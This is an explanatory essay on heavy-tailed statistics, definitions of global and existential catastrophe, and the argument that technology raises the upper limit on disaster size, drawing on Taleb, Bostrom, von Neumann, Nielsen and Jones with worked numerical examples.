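# How technology makes rare events more extreme, and whether it makes a total catastrophe possible

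## Rare events, their size, and what counts as a global catastrophe

A global catastrophe is an event that does serious damage to human well-being across the world. For most of history, even the worst disasters that people caused ruined only a city, a country or a region. One argument holds that as technology advances, a single discovery, accident or attack can affect more people, so the best rare events become better and the worst become worse, until a bad one could affect everybody. The argument's terms come partly from statistics, which describes how the sizes of events vary, and partly from a young field that studies threats to humanity as a whole. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, found that the field grew from around ten documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023.

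### Thin tails and heavy tails

A rare event belongs to a type that happens seldom relative to the period under study. It can be good, like a scientific breakthrough, or bad, like an earthquake. The severity of a harmful event is how much harm it does, measured in deaths, in cost or as a share of the population. A probability distribution shows how likely each level of severity is for one type of event. Its tail covers the largest and rarest events.

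Adult height has a thin tail. It is the standard example of a quantity with a typical scale, where measurements cluster around one value, and Newman uses it in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*. The tallest man on record stood 2.72 metres, only 1.6 times the American average. Deaths in wars have no such scale. In the 95 wars between states covered by *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019), battle deaths range from 1,000, the minimum for inclusion, to 16.6 million in the Second World War. Clauset imagines a United States where heights vary in the same general way as war deaths but keep their real average of 1.7 metres. Some 180 million Americans would be 17 centimetres tall, nearly 60,000 would be as tall as the real record holder, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. In a heavy-tailed distribution like this, probability falls so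 slowly with size that a few events can account for most of the total.

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes on probability, gives a way to tell thin tails from heavy ones in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020). An extreme total usually comes from several unusual contributions when tails are thin, and from a single one when they are heavy. For example, if two people picked at random have a combined height of 4.1 metres, which is very unlikely, the best guess is that each is 2.05 metres tall, not that one is 4 metres and the other 10 centimetres. If their combined wealth is $36 million, the best guess is that one of them has almost all of it and the other has about $1,000.

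Taleb calls the first kind of domain "Mediocristan" and the second "Extremistan", and illustrated them with body weight and book sales in a 2008 talk, *The Future Has Always Been Crazier Than We Thought*. Adding the heaviest person in the world to a large sample barely changes the average weight, whereas a handful of best-sellers dominate sales of the 16,000 novels published in English each year. Extremistan contains welcome surprises as well as disasters, and Taleb's list of world-changing events includes both the personal computer and the First World War.

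### The Pareto distribution and the trouble with averages

The simplest model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution:

P(X > x) = (m/x)^a

The left side is the probability that an event is larger than some size x. On the right, m is the smallest size counted and a is the tail index, which sets how quickly probability falls as size grows. Doubling the size divides the probability by the same number, 2^a, however far out in the tail one starts. With an index of 1, an event that kills more than 2,000 people is half as likely as one that kills more than 1,000, and an event that kills more than 2 million is half as likely as one that kills more than 1 million. The bell curve, which describes heights well, lacks this property. The chance of landing more than three standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above the average is about 1 in 740, and the chance of landing more than six above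 is about one in a billion, so this doubling divides the chance by more than a million.

A lower index means a heavier tail. With an index of 3, one event in a thousand is more than ten times the minimum size, and one in a million is more than a hundred times the minimum. With an index of 1, those shares are one in ten and one in a hundred. With an index of 0.5, they are about one in three and one in ten. Some papers instead report the exponent of the density (the curve that gives the relative probability of each size), which is always one higher than the tail index. Clauset's exponent for wars, 1.53, is of this kind, so the tail index for wars is about 0.53.

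The average of a Pareto distribution with minimum m and index a is m × a/(a − 1). At an index of 3 the average event is one and a half times the minimum, and at 1.1 it is eleven times the minimum. At 1 or below the formula no longer applies because the average is infinite, and the average of recorded events never settles, since ever larger events keep pulling it up as the record lengthens. The toll of a real war is capped by the world's population, and perhaps at a lower level by the weapons of the day, so the true average is finite. But with an index below 1 it depends heavily on where that upper limit lies. At an index of 0.53, raising the limit tenfold roughly triples the average severity, while the odds of an ordinary war hardly change. A change in what is physically possible can therefore greatly raise the average severity before the record shows any difference.

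Even where a finite average exists, past events are a poor guide to it. According to *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, 92 percent of observations fall below the true average in the distribution behind the familiar "80/20" rule, in which a fifth of the people own four-fifths of the land. The average of a short record will probably be too low because the record misses the rare, very large events, though it may be far too high if the record happens to include one. More data improves the estimate only slowly. Matching the accuracy that 30 observations give for a bell curve would take about a hundred billion observations from the 80/20 distribution.

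The worst event on record is misleading in a similar way. Taleb's example is an engineer who builds levees to hold the highest flood ever measured. That flood beat the previous record, so levees built to the previous record would have been too low. The next record will probably be only a little larger than the last if the tail is thin, but it may be several times larger if the tail is heavy. Under a Pareto distribution with an index of 1.5, events above any given threshold average three times that threshold, so large events have no typical size.

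Heavy tails make most periods quieter, which adds to the difficulty. Under a bell curve, 68 percent of observations fall within one standard deviation of the average. Taleb reports that when the tails are fat in the way seen in financial markets, the figure rises to between 75 and 95 percent. Quiet periods last longer, and the departures from them are larger. This is also why Taleb objects to comparing deaths from Ebola with deaths from falls off ladders. The number of deaths from falls last year is a fair forecast of next year's, but a year with few Ebola deaths is a poor guide to how bad an epidemic could be.

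Statisticians can partly correct for this by estimating the tail index from the events they have and then calculating the average from the formula, which takes some account of very large events that have not yet occurred. But the result is only as good as the fitted curve, and Clauset warns that uncertainty tends to be greatest in the upper tail, where the largest and rarest events lie.

### Scope and intensity

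A disaster that kills a tenth of the people in every country can have the same death toll as one that kills everyone in a few countries. *Existential Risks*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), separates such events by classifying risks by scope, meaning the size of the group at risk, and by intensity, meaning how badly each member of the group would suffer. Scope can be personal, local or global. Intensity is endurable if people can recover or find ways to cope, and terminal if the event kills its victims or cripples them for good. A life sentence in prison and the permanent enslavement of a people are both terminal in this sense.

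| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | The theft of Ernest Hemingway's early manuscripts, 1922 | The death of Pierre Curie in a street accident, 1906 |
| Local | The Chernobyl nuclear accident, 1986 | The annihilation of several American Indian nations |
| Global | The influenza pandemic of 1918 | None so far |

"Endurable" is a rather cold technical term. It covers the Black Death, which may have killed a third of Europe's people, and Bostrom also applies it to a world war with conventional weapons. How an event is classified also depends on whose standpoint one takes. A Nazi-style empire that ruled the world for a decade would be endurable for humanity but terminal for the peoples it persecuted.

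Classifying a future event is harder still, because it depends on what scientists believe at the time. Bostrom treated a nuclear war between India and Pakistan as a possible local terminal disaster for the cities most likely to be hit. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, cites a 2022 estimate that such a war could kill more than 2 billion people, mostly through crop failures after smoke dimmed the sun. That would make its scope global. Another team of modellers expects much less smoke and milder effects.

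Bostrom's third dimension is probability, by which he means the best estimate people can make with the knowledge they have. On this view, the first atomic bomb test, in 1945, carried an existential risk. Some of those involved feared that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but they could not entirely rule it out at the time.

Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković later added a fourth scope to the grid, "transgenerational", for events that affect future generations. *A New Typology of Risks*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), makes the fair objection that the first three scopes measure how far harm extends in space, while the fourth measures how long it lasts. A single axis cannot show both, because how widely an event spreads does not determine how long its effects last.

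### Global and existential catastrophes

The empty cell in the table is for existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Humanity cannot recover from an existential catastrophe, whereas the survivors of other global catastrophes may rebuild, even if it takes them centuries.

The line between a very large disaster and a global catastrophe is vague. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes two thresholds in use. Bostrom and Ćirković suggested 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, while the Global Challenges Foundation, which funds work on such risks, uses the death of a tenth of the world's population. With more than 8 billion people alive, the second threshold is over 800 million deaths, more than eighty times the first. The 1918 influenza falls between the two. It killed an estimated 17.4 million to 100 million people, which is more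 than the first threshold but only 1 to 5 percent of humanity. Anyone estimating how often global catastrophes happen therefore needs to state which threshold they are using.

Definitions of existential risk also differ. Since 2022, Title 6 of the U.S. Code (*Domestic Security*) has defined it as only the potential for human extinction. This definition is easy to understand, but it leaves out outcomes that many scholars consider about as bad. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) describe a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth, makes rebellion impossible and lasts for thousands of years, until a volcanic eruption ruins agriculture and the last people starve. If only extinction counts, the catastrophe is the eruption, even though the takeover had long since destroyed most of what humanity could have hoped for.

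Bostrom's wording refers to lost potential, so it places the catastrophe at the takeover. But if the regime leaves a slight chance of escape, the loss might not be permanent, and it is unclear whether the definition applies. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore use expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each multiplied by its probability. They define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Suppose that a free future is worth 100 units, a future under the regime is worth nothing, and the chance of escape is 1 percent. The takeover then cuts expected value from about 100 units to 1, so it counts as an existential catastrophe on the day it happens, even if people later escape.

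In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves reviews the competing definitions and tentatively favours one based on expected value. She argues that "potential", once properly spelled out, amounts to expected value. This definition depends on judgements about which futures are good and how likely they are, and people disagree about both. Some philosophers doubt that extinction would be enormously bad, but they could still agree that a permanent worldwide tyranny would be.

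### Existential eucatastrophe

A sudden event might greatly increase the expected value of the future instead of destroying most of it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call this an existential eucatastrophe. They call the chance of such an event "existential hope", to match existential risk. J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the unexpected turn for the better near the end of a fairy tale. An escape from the worldwide regime would be an existential eucatastrophe, since it would raise expected value from 1 back to 100.

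Their main historical example is the origin of life, and they add the rise of multicellular life and of intelligence, if these were not bound to happen. Greaves also lists the industrial revolution and, among future candidates, the settlement of space and advanced AI that is friendly to people. A new vaccine or a better crop may save millions of lives and still change the expected value of humanity's future only slightly, so most of the great benefits of technology are not eucatastrophes. The past candidates are hard to use as evidence about rare good events, because three of them came before humans existed and the industrial revolution took generations.

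Greaves also doubts that pursuing eucatastrophes is always a separate task from preventing catastrophes. Suppose the future is worth 100 units if humanity settles other planets and nothing otherwise, and the odds are even. The expected value is 50. Success would double that and failure would reduce it to zero, so anything that raises the chance of success both reduces existential risk and increases existential hope. The two tasks differ when one outcome is already close to certain. If the chance of success is 99 percent, the expected value is 99, so success would add only one unit, too little to count as a eucatastrophe, while failure would still destroy all 99.

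## The argument that technology enlarges both the best and the worst events

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Technology increases what a single act, accident or discovery can affect.
2. Much the same capabilities serve benefit and harm.
3. The Earth is finite, so if the reach of events keeps growing, it eventually covers everyone.
4. Hence the largest possible benefits and the largest possible harms both grow, and the largest harm can become total.

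Reach means the share of the world's people or territory that one event can affect. It is close to what Bostrom calls scope, and it does not measure intensity. A rumour can reach everyone with a telephone and hurt almost nobody. The conclusion therefore requires at least one kind of event that both reaches everyone and harms each person badly, which the premises do not quite establish. The "if" in premise 3 is another weakness, because reach could grow for centuries and then level off before it covered the whole world. A self-sufficient colony on another planet would also put some people out of range again.

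The philosopher Hans Jonas gave the classic statement of premise 1. In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1973) argued that all earlier ethics assumed that human action has a short range. He begins with a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone* that marvels at human cleverness. In the chorus, people plough the earth and net the sea, yet the earth never wears out and the sea never runs out of fish. Rules such as "love thy neighbour" suited that world, because the people whom anyone could help or hurt lived nearby and at the same time. Jonas thought that modern technology had ended that world, because the effects of ordinary, well-meant acts now spread across the planet and into the future, where they accumulate and often cannot be undone.

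The growth in weapons' destructive power can be roughly measured. *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (Historical Evaluation and Research Organization, 1964), a study by military historians for the US Army, lists 18 major advances, from the long Macedonian pike of about 359 BC to the atomic bomb. It also sets out an index of lethality that takes account of range, accuracy and the number of people one strike could hit. *This Is the Deadliest Weapon in History* (24/7 Wall St., 2023) gives a sword's score as 20 and a one-megaton hydrogen bomb's as 661.5 million, about 33 million times as high. But the index describes what a weapon could do in theory, and armies changed how they fought. Napoleonic infantry stood shoulder to shoulder, two or three ranks deep. Accurate rifles, machine guns and explosive shells made that formation hopeless, so armies spread out. Over four centuries the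 share of soldiers killed or wounded in battle fell, which suggests that the most harm a weapon can do may rise enormously without raising the usual toll.

### Von Neumann's mechanism

In *Can We Survive Technology?*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1955), then a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, explained why faster technology made the things people did larger instead of just letting them finish sooner. He wrote the essay for a *Fortune* magazine series in which prominent Americans imagined the country in 1980. The series was called "The Fabulous Future" (Ellenberg, *Americans to Celebrate*, 2025), but von Neumann described a crisis.

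In his account, the industrial revolution brought cheaper energy, easier control over what people and machines do, and faster communications. Each made the other two more effective, and together they let people carry out large operations in industry, trade, politics and migration faster. Yet the operations mostly took as long as before, because their length depends on human reaction times and habits, which hardly change. People used the extra speed to do bigger things in the same time. For example, a merchant whose orders travel ten times faster still works all year but trades over a larger area.

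Travel gives a numerical example of the same pattern. Marchetti (1994), in *Anthropological Invariants in Travel Behavior*, drew on fieldwork by the World Bank analyst Yacov Zahavi, who found that people worldwide travel for an average of about an hour a day. If that hour covers the trip out and back, someone who walks at 5 kilometres an hour can go 2.5 kilometres from home, which gives a territory of about 20 square kilometres. The average territory of a Greek village is 22 square kilometres. Berlin in 1800 also had a radius of 2.5 kilometres. After trams, underground trains and cars arrived, its radius reached about 20 kilometres, which fits an average speed of 40 kilometres an hour. Since area grows with the square of distance, an eightfold gain in speed made 64 times as much territory accessible. Bertrand Russell, quoted in Futility Closet's *Marchetti's Constant* (2025), also noticed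 that a worker who once walked half an hour to work still spends half an hour getting there, but from a more distant suburb.

Marchetti extended the idea to states. Chinese empires whose messengers walked and those whose messengers rode horses both grew until a return trip between the capital and the border took about a month. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart, so by that rule a messenger who averaged 56 kilometres an hour, day and night, could serve an empire that covered the planet. Airliners fly more than ten times faster. But Marchetti also found that differences of language or government cut telephone calls between cities to about a tenth of what the cities' size and distance would otherwise predict. Borders limit how far trade and conversation spread, but they do much less to stop smoke or a virus.

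For nearly two centuries there was room for this growth, because industry could expand into new territory and political units grew large enough to manage it. Von Neumann called this room the "safety factor", and he thought it was running out because technological operations were approaching the size of the Earth. The earliest signs appeared in war. By 1940, he wrote, even the larger countries of continental western Europe were too small as military units, and only Russia could suffer a major defeat without collapsing. After 1945, better aircraft and communications might have made Russia too small as well, even without nuclear weapons. He expected that existing nations would soon be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900.

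Human slowness also weakens defence. Von Neumann feared that a minor invention in nuclear weaponry could decide a war before the other side could devise a countermeasure. In earlier periods a fleet could lose an empire in an afternoon, but navies changed slowly enough to be fairly safe from technical surprise.

Some of his forecasts were poor. He thought that energy might be free within a few decades and that people would be deliberately altering the climate on a huge scale, though he warned readers that most first guesses about the effects of technology are wrong. These errors don't undermine the mechanism, which depends only on human habits changing more slowly than machines. But it explains only why events affect larger areas, not how much harm they do there.

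### Histories that might have happened

The crisis that von Neumann expected by 1980 did not end in catastrophe. Either the danger was smaller than he thought or people were lucky. The economist Adam Salisbury argued that people were lucky in *New Optimism Ignores Our Potential for Catastrophe* (Palladium, 2020), an essay against Steven Pinker and others who take comfort from falling violence.

Salisbury asks readers to imagine a century running many times over, with small details changed each time. A curve shows how often each outcome would occur, from worst to best. Actual history is a single draw from that curve. Small details can matter a great deal. On 8 November 1939 Hitler ended a speech in Munich an hour early because fog had forced him to take a train instead of a plane. Thirteen minutes later a bomb went off near where he had been standing and killed eight people.

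Salisbury's curve for the 17th century covers a narrow range of outcomes. In some versions of the century Isaac Newton's parents never meet, and in others the Thirty Years' War never starts. But in no version could armies with swords and muskets have threatened the human species, and in none does anyone invent nuclear fusion. His curve for the 20th century has more weight on good outcomes, such as longer lives, but also a "grim left tail" of unprecedented catastrophes. Salisbury dates this tail from Trinity, the first test of a nuclear bomb. The test took place on 16 July 1945, according to the National Park Service's *Trinity Site* page, not on 6 July, as his article says. Bostrom likewise describes existential risks as a recent phenomenon. Both mean disasters that people cause, since a large asteroid could have struck in any century.

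Salisbury's main evidence for the tail is a near miss. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the US Navy dropped depth charges near a Soviet submarine that had lost contact with Moscow. The captain concluded that war had begun and wanted to launch a nuclear weapon, and the political officer agreed. The launch also needed the consent of a third officer, Vasily Arkhipov, who refused. Salisbury thinks a launch would very likely have led to all-out nuclear war.

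A near miss is good evidence that a worse history was possible, but weak evidence of how often it would happen if history were rerun, because nobody can observe the other runs. Salisbury also starts from a bell curve, which he admits is a simplification and which probably makes his case look weaker than it is. Cutting off the far ends of a bell curve removes almost nothing, whereas the position of the cut-off matters far more for a distribution with a heavy tail, like that of deaths in war.

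His claim that technology enlarges the best events has less support than his claim about the worst. Lower infant mortality and longer lives came from many discoveries over several generations, whereas a nuclear war could happen in an afternoon. His examples show that good outcomes became more common and bad ones became more extreme, but not that single good events grew as much as single bad ones.

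### Power in the hands of small groups

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), Michael Nielsen, a scientist who has written a textbook on neural networks, draws one curve for the good that an individual or small group can do with easily available technology, and another for the damage. Both curves rise as people understand the world better. He leaves out the leaders of major powers, who have long been able to destroy civilisation.

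When Anders Behring Breivik murdered 77 people in Norway, the country grieved, but humanity was in no danger. In the 1980s and 1990s, the Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo sought weapons that would kill nearly everyone. Nielsen thinks such weapons are probably far easier to develop today. If the damage a small group can do keeps growing, such a group will at some point be able to cause a global catastrophe. Nielsen knows of no cheap and simple method, but he expects people will eventually discover such "recipes for ruin".

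The worry is older than his essay. Physics Today's *Is humanity on the eve of destruction?* (2006) covered a lecture in which the astronomer Martin Rees told a festival audience, "In a global village there will be global village idiots." Rees had in mind people with the mentality of an arsonist or a writer of computer viruses. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has a similar fear. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his warning that AI could make it much easier for disturbed people who lack skill to kill on a large scale, above all with biology.

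The risk of a global catastrophe depends partly on how many people are able to cause one. Suppose each such person has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year. With ten such people, the yearly risk is one in 100,000. With a million, it is 63 percent. Nielsen's picture therefore includes a claim about how likely the worst event is, while the four numbered steps concern only how large it can be.

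Nielsen also gives the best objection to his own argument, which is that individuals have gained a great deal of power over the past four centuries, yet people have become safer from one another. Better institutions and stronger norms may have limited the harm an individual can do in practice, even as the tools improved. The harm also depends on the society in which the tools are used. Weaponised smallpox, for example, would do less damage in a population that has some immunity, can make vaccines quickly and trusts its health officials.

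Nielsen still expects the dangers to outweigh the benefits unless people work much harder at safety, particularly if AI speeds up discovery. He acknowledges that this expectation rests on intuition, which varies with training. He suspects many economists are unconvinced because they have little sense of how much undiscovered potential the physical world holds, while physicists are often just as naive about economics. Neither group can settle the question by pointing to the past, because the answer depends on discoveries people have yet to make.

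### Three claims that the argument does not make

The largest possible disaster can grow while disasters of its kind become rarer, so this argument does not predict that disasters will become more frequent. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013), the political scientist James Fearon found that wars appear to have been less frequent when military technology and organisation favoured the attacker. Europe had more wars between 1648 and 1789, when defenders had the advantage, than in the unusually peaceful 19th century, and the earlier wars were bloodier on average. This evidence is only indirect, because an advantage in attack differs from destructive power, but it suggests that the frequency of wars cannot be inferred from the weapons available. The expected number of deaths also depends on how severe wars are. If wars became half as common while a tenfold higher limit tripled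 their average severity, expected deaths would still rise by half.

The argument is also compatible with life getting better. In his preface to *The Era of Global Risk*, by Beard, Rees and colleagues (2023), Rees writes that most people in most countries are living at the best time in history so far, but that a disaster in one region will now cascade around the world. Salisbury, writing in Palladium, cites figures showing that child mortality fell from 43 percent to 4 percent in two centuries. The argument is about what could happen, which such figures don't measure. It is much harder to say whether humanity's prospects have improved on balance, because even a small chance of losing everything might outweigh large and steady gains.

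The argument doesn't require every technology to be dangerous. The most destructive capability that people possess sets the upper limit on how bad an event can be, and harmless inventions don't lower it. Von Neumann made the stronger claim that danger is intrinsic to technological power, and that the more useful a technique could be, the more it can destabilise the world. This is too strong as a general law, since some extremely useful inventions, such as spectacles, haven't been destabilising.

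### Whether benefit and harm draw on the same capabilities

Vaccines are a hard case for premise 2 because they seem almost wholly benign. A vaccine is of little use as a weapon, and it makes a population harder to attack with one. But virology as a field has a large overlap between benefit and harm, because understanding how viruses infect their hosts, and how the body resists them, also helps anyone who wants to overcome that resistance. Nielsen mentions mousepox, which researchers made lethal by accident. Later work produced a form that killed even vaccinated mice, and some scientists fear that a similar change would make smallpox deadly to vaccinated people.

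Nuclear weapons are a harder case for the claim that technology enlarges both the best and the worst events. A hydrogen bomb has little use except to destroy or to threaten destruction, though the threat may have prevented some wars. Von Neumann nevertheless saw nuclear weapons as extreme members of a family of technologies that includes useful ways to release energy and to turn one element into another. He noted that for most of the first fifteen years of reactor technology, the main aim was to produce plutonium, and electricity came second. But even when good and harmful uses share a capability, the best outcome may not be as large as the worst. Nuclear power never made energy as free as air, as he had hoped it might, while a nuclear war could kill billions of people.

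Von Neumann discussed climate control at length, and there the same act could bring both benefit and harm. A microscopically thin layer of coloured material on polar ice would make it reflect less sunlight, melt it and change the local climate. He guessed that this would take an investment comparable to building the railways. The knowledge needed to weaken hurricanes would also be useful for climatic warfare. Even a well-meant project could do damage, since measures in the Arctic might alter the weather in temperate countries, and he thought it far from obvious which regions would gain or lose.

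This overlap makes dangerous technologies hard to give up. Von Neumann thought the sciences were so intertwined that, in the long run, people could suppress the harmful parts only by ending technological progress. Governments had tried to keep military science apart from open science, but their secrets lasted perhaps five years. A ban would have to be permanent and worldwide. Any country that broke it would gain an advantage over those that complied, even if the banned weapon had no peaceful use.

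## Five ways the largest possible event can grow

Technology can make extreme events worse in at least five ways:

- Every event of a kind becomes larger by the same factor.
- The tail becomes heavier.
- More events happen, which gives more chances for an extreme one.
- Separate places come to depend on the same thing and fail together.
- The upper limit on severity rises.

An imaginary hazard makes the five ways easier to compare. Suppose its death tolls follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 10,000 deaths and a tail index of 1.5. The probability that a given event kills more than 80 million people, about 1 percent of humanity and 8,000 times the minimum, is then 8,000^−1.5, or about 1.4 in a million. These are round numbers for illustration, not estimates for any real hazard.

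### Larger events, heavier tails and more events

If every event becomes ten times as deadly, the minimum rises to 100,000 deaths and the threshold is 800 times the minimum. The probability that an event passes the threshold rises about 32-fold, to 44 in a million. People would soon notice this, because the median event would go from about 16,000 deaths to about 160,000.

A heavier tail is much harder to notice. If the index falls from 1.5 to 1.0 and the minimum stays at 10,000 deaths, the median event grows only from 16,000 deaths to 20,000. But the probability of an event exceeding 80 million deaths becomes about 89 times as high, reaching one in 8,000. The table shows how many events in a million would exceed each death toll.

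| Deaths | Original hazard | Every event ten times larger | Index lowered to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 31,600 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 31,600 | 10,000 |
| 10 million | 32 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 80 million | 1.4 | 44 | 125 |
| 800 million | 0.04 | 1.4 | 12.5 |

The two changes have the same effect at 10 million deaths. Above that, the heavier tail is worse, by a margin that keeps widening.

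The largest event also grows when events become more frequent, even if no single event becomes more dangerous. If the hazard strikes 100 times a century, the chance that at least one event kills more than 80 million people is about one in 7,000. With 1,000 events, it is about one in 700. The worst event of a typical century also grows, from about 280,000 deaths to 1.3 million. Newman shows that the largest of n events from a Pareto distribution grows in proportion to n^(1/a), where a is the tail index. At an index of 1.5, ten times as many events make the largest one about 4.6 times as large.

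### Places that fail together

Suppose humanity is divided into 100 regions of 80 million people, each with a 1 percent chance of ruin in any year. On average, humanity loses one region a year, whether the regions are independent or so fully linked that they all fail together. But the chance of losing all 100 in the same year is 10^−200 if they are independent and 1 percent if they are fully linked. Common-cause failure is when many places or systems fail at once because they depend on the same thing.

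The linked world also looks safer most of the time. At least one region falls in about 63 years out of 100 if the regions are independent, but in only 1 year out of 100 if they are linked. Someone who watched the linked world for 50 years would have a 61 percent chance of seeing no losses.

Most real dangers lie between these extremes, but even a small shared cause greatly raises the chance of losing every region at once. Suppose local causes account for 99 percent of each region's risk, and a cause that strikes every region at once accounts for the other 1 percent. Each region's yearly risk is still 1 percent, but the chance of losing everything is one in 10,000 a year, which is 10^196 times the chance for independent regions. A government that studied only its own region's history would have almost no way to detect the shared risk.

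### A higher limit

Suppose instead that the imaginary hazard can kill at most 10 million people, because nothing people have built can reach more than that. The chance of 80 million deaths is then zero, and it stays zero even if events become a thousand times as common or the tail becomes heavier. If a new technology raises the limit to 8 billion and the curve continues as before, the chance rises to about 1.4 in a million.

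A technology that makes every event larger also raises the limit, because the largest possible event grows with the rest. A tenfold increase would raise the limit from 10 million deaths to 100 million, making an event that kills 80 million possible. A technology that raises only the limit leaves ordinary events unchanged.

Two thought experiments in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* show how a higher limit on the size of an event differs from a larger number of events. In the first, an average person can easily make a hydrogen bomb. One person would be unlikely to devastate civilisation, because they would have to carry hundreds of bombs to hundreds of cities without getting caught, but hundreds of people might each destroy one city. In the second, five people with moderate skills need a year to make a biological agent, but a single release could kill billions. Bostrom concludes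 that a civilisation is in danger if moderate harm is extremely easy to cause, or if extreme harm is moderately easy to cause.

### Invention as a search through combinations

Inventions set the upper limit, so we need to know how fast the most extreme invention grows. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, the economist Charles Jones (2022) models this for beneficial inventions by treating each idea as a recipe. Each ingredient is either in the recipe or not, so N ingredients allow 2^N recipes. Ten ingredients give 1,024 recipes, and twenty give just over a million. Each recipe's productivity is drawn at random from one fixed distribution, and society uses only the best recipe found so far. Most recipes are worthless. George Akerlof reportedly asked whether most combinations weren't "like chicken ice cream" when his colleague, the economist Paul Romer, talked about how many were possible.

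After K recipes, the chance that the next one beats the record is about 1/K, because each recipe is as likely as any other to be the best. Jones compares this to the weather in Palo Alto. If the climate is stable and there are K days of measurements, the chance that today is the hottest so far is about 1/K. The 1/K chance holds for any continuous distribution, including one with an upper limit.

The tail of the productivity distribution determines how much the record improves. Going from ten ingredients to twenty multiplies the number of recipes by about a thousand. If productivity has a Pareto tail with an index of 1.5, the best recipe becomes about 100 times as good. If it has an exponential tail, which is much thinner, the best recipe becomes only twice as good, because the record grows with the logarithm of the number of recipes. If productivity follows a bell curve, the best recipe improves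 by about half.

An earlier model by Samuel Kortum could explain steady economic growth only with a Pareto tail. Jones showed that a thin tail is enough if the number of ingredients grows exponentially, because the number of recipes then grows far faster. The two models make different predictions about patents. Under a Pareto tail each new record is a large step, so a constant flow of valuable ideas can sustain growth, whereas under a thin tail the steps are small and the flow has to increase. American inventors received roughly 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fits Kortum's model. But the US patent office granted 390,000 patents in 2019, about half of them to foreign inventors, and a separate count of breakthrough patents rose more than twentyfold in a century.

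Jones thinks this favours thin tails, though legal reforms may have changed what counts as a patent. Studies of what inventions earn suggest heavier tails. According to *Nurturing Breakthroughs* (2007), the values of new drugs are compatible with an extremely heavy Pareto tail, with an index of about two-thirds. But a less extreme curve was a better fit for a sample of about 800 valuable patents, so the question is open.

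Inventors show little sign of running out of combinations. Jones cites research showing that the share of US patents based on a new combination of existing technologies rose from half in the 1800s to more than three-quarters in recent decades. Entirely new technologies now appear more slowly, but *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (2014) found that the number of possible combinations has kept growing because each invention draws on more components than before.

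### Whether the model carries over to harmful discoveries

Part of the model still applies if deadliness replaces productivity. The deadliness of the deadliest recipe people know is also a record, so it can only rise unless they forget that recipe. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, which represent beneficial inventions, or grey, which represent harmful or mixed ones. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

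Jones assumes that the distribution of recipes never changes. The hydrogen bomb was always possible, and people only had to find it. The upper limit on events therefore rises because people make more draws from the stock of inventions. The limit should creep upwards if the deadliness of inventions has a thin tail, and jump if it has a heavy one. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that for Pareto draws the ratio between one record and the next does not approach one, so new records can always be far larger than old ones. Nuclear weapons look like a jump. The American Castle Bravo test in 1954 released about a thousand times as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb had nine years earlier. But this is a single case, and people remember it because it was extreme.

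The comparison fails because society as a whole doesn't choose which harmful ideas get used. Society can throw away chicken ice cream, and a bad idea of that kind wastes only the time it takes to reject it. A harmful idea can do its damage even if nearly everyone rejects it, because one willing user is enough. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the few people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. A harmful idea can also add to the danger without beating the record, since a new weapon that is less deadly than a hydrogen bomb but far easier to make could be the greater danger.

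The 1/K rule is therefore the wrong one for harmful discoveries. A harmful recipe matters if it is deadly enough and easy enough to use, and the chance of that doesn't shrink as the stock of recipes grows. Suppose one recipe in a million is disastrous. The chance that the book contains at least one disastrous recipe is 0.1 percent with ten ingredients and 65 percent with twenty. Jones's own paper on dangerous research, *Life and Growth* (2013), describes a "Russian roulette" economy instead of using the best-of-many model. In that economy, each round of research will probably make people richer but carries a small, fixed chance of killing them.

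Testing is also riskier, because the test of a dangerous technology may itself be the disaster. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test, scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. They assumed that only one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would contribute to the reaction, but the other contributed even more, and the yield was 15 megatons. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

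The main objection to the 65 percent figure is that inventors do not draw ideas at random. Clancy, in *when technology goes bad*, gives three reasons why inventions have tended to be beneficial. Inventing takes work, and people mostly do it to make things they or their customers want. Research at the frontier takes large teams, which are hard to assemble for a purpose that has to stay secret. And technological progress gives the authorities better tools for catching people who try to develop harmful technology. Jones makes a related point about useful ideas, noting that chess grandmasters find good moves without examining every line of play, and that the mathematician Henri Poincaré thought fruitless combinations of ideas never enter an inventor's mind.

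This filter works best against inventions whose only purpose is to hurt people, though military research still gets past it because large organisations can work in secret. It does little to stop inventions that are both useful and dangerous, or to prevent side effects that nobody foresaw, such as those of fossil fuels. Clancy shares Amodei's worry that AI could make a large team unnecessary.

Jones also assumes that draws are independent, and leaves dependent draws to later research. Recipes that share most of their ingredients probably have similar effects, so a million recipes may amount to far fewer separate chances of disaster. That would lower the 65 percent figure, perhaps by a lot.

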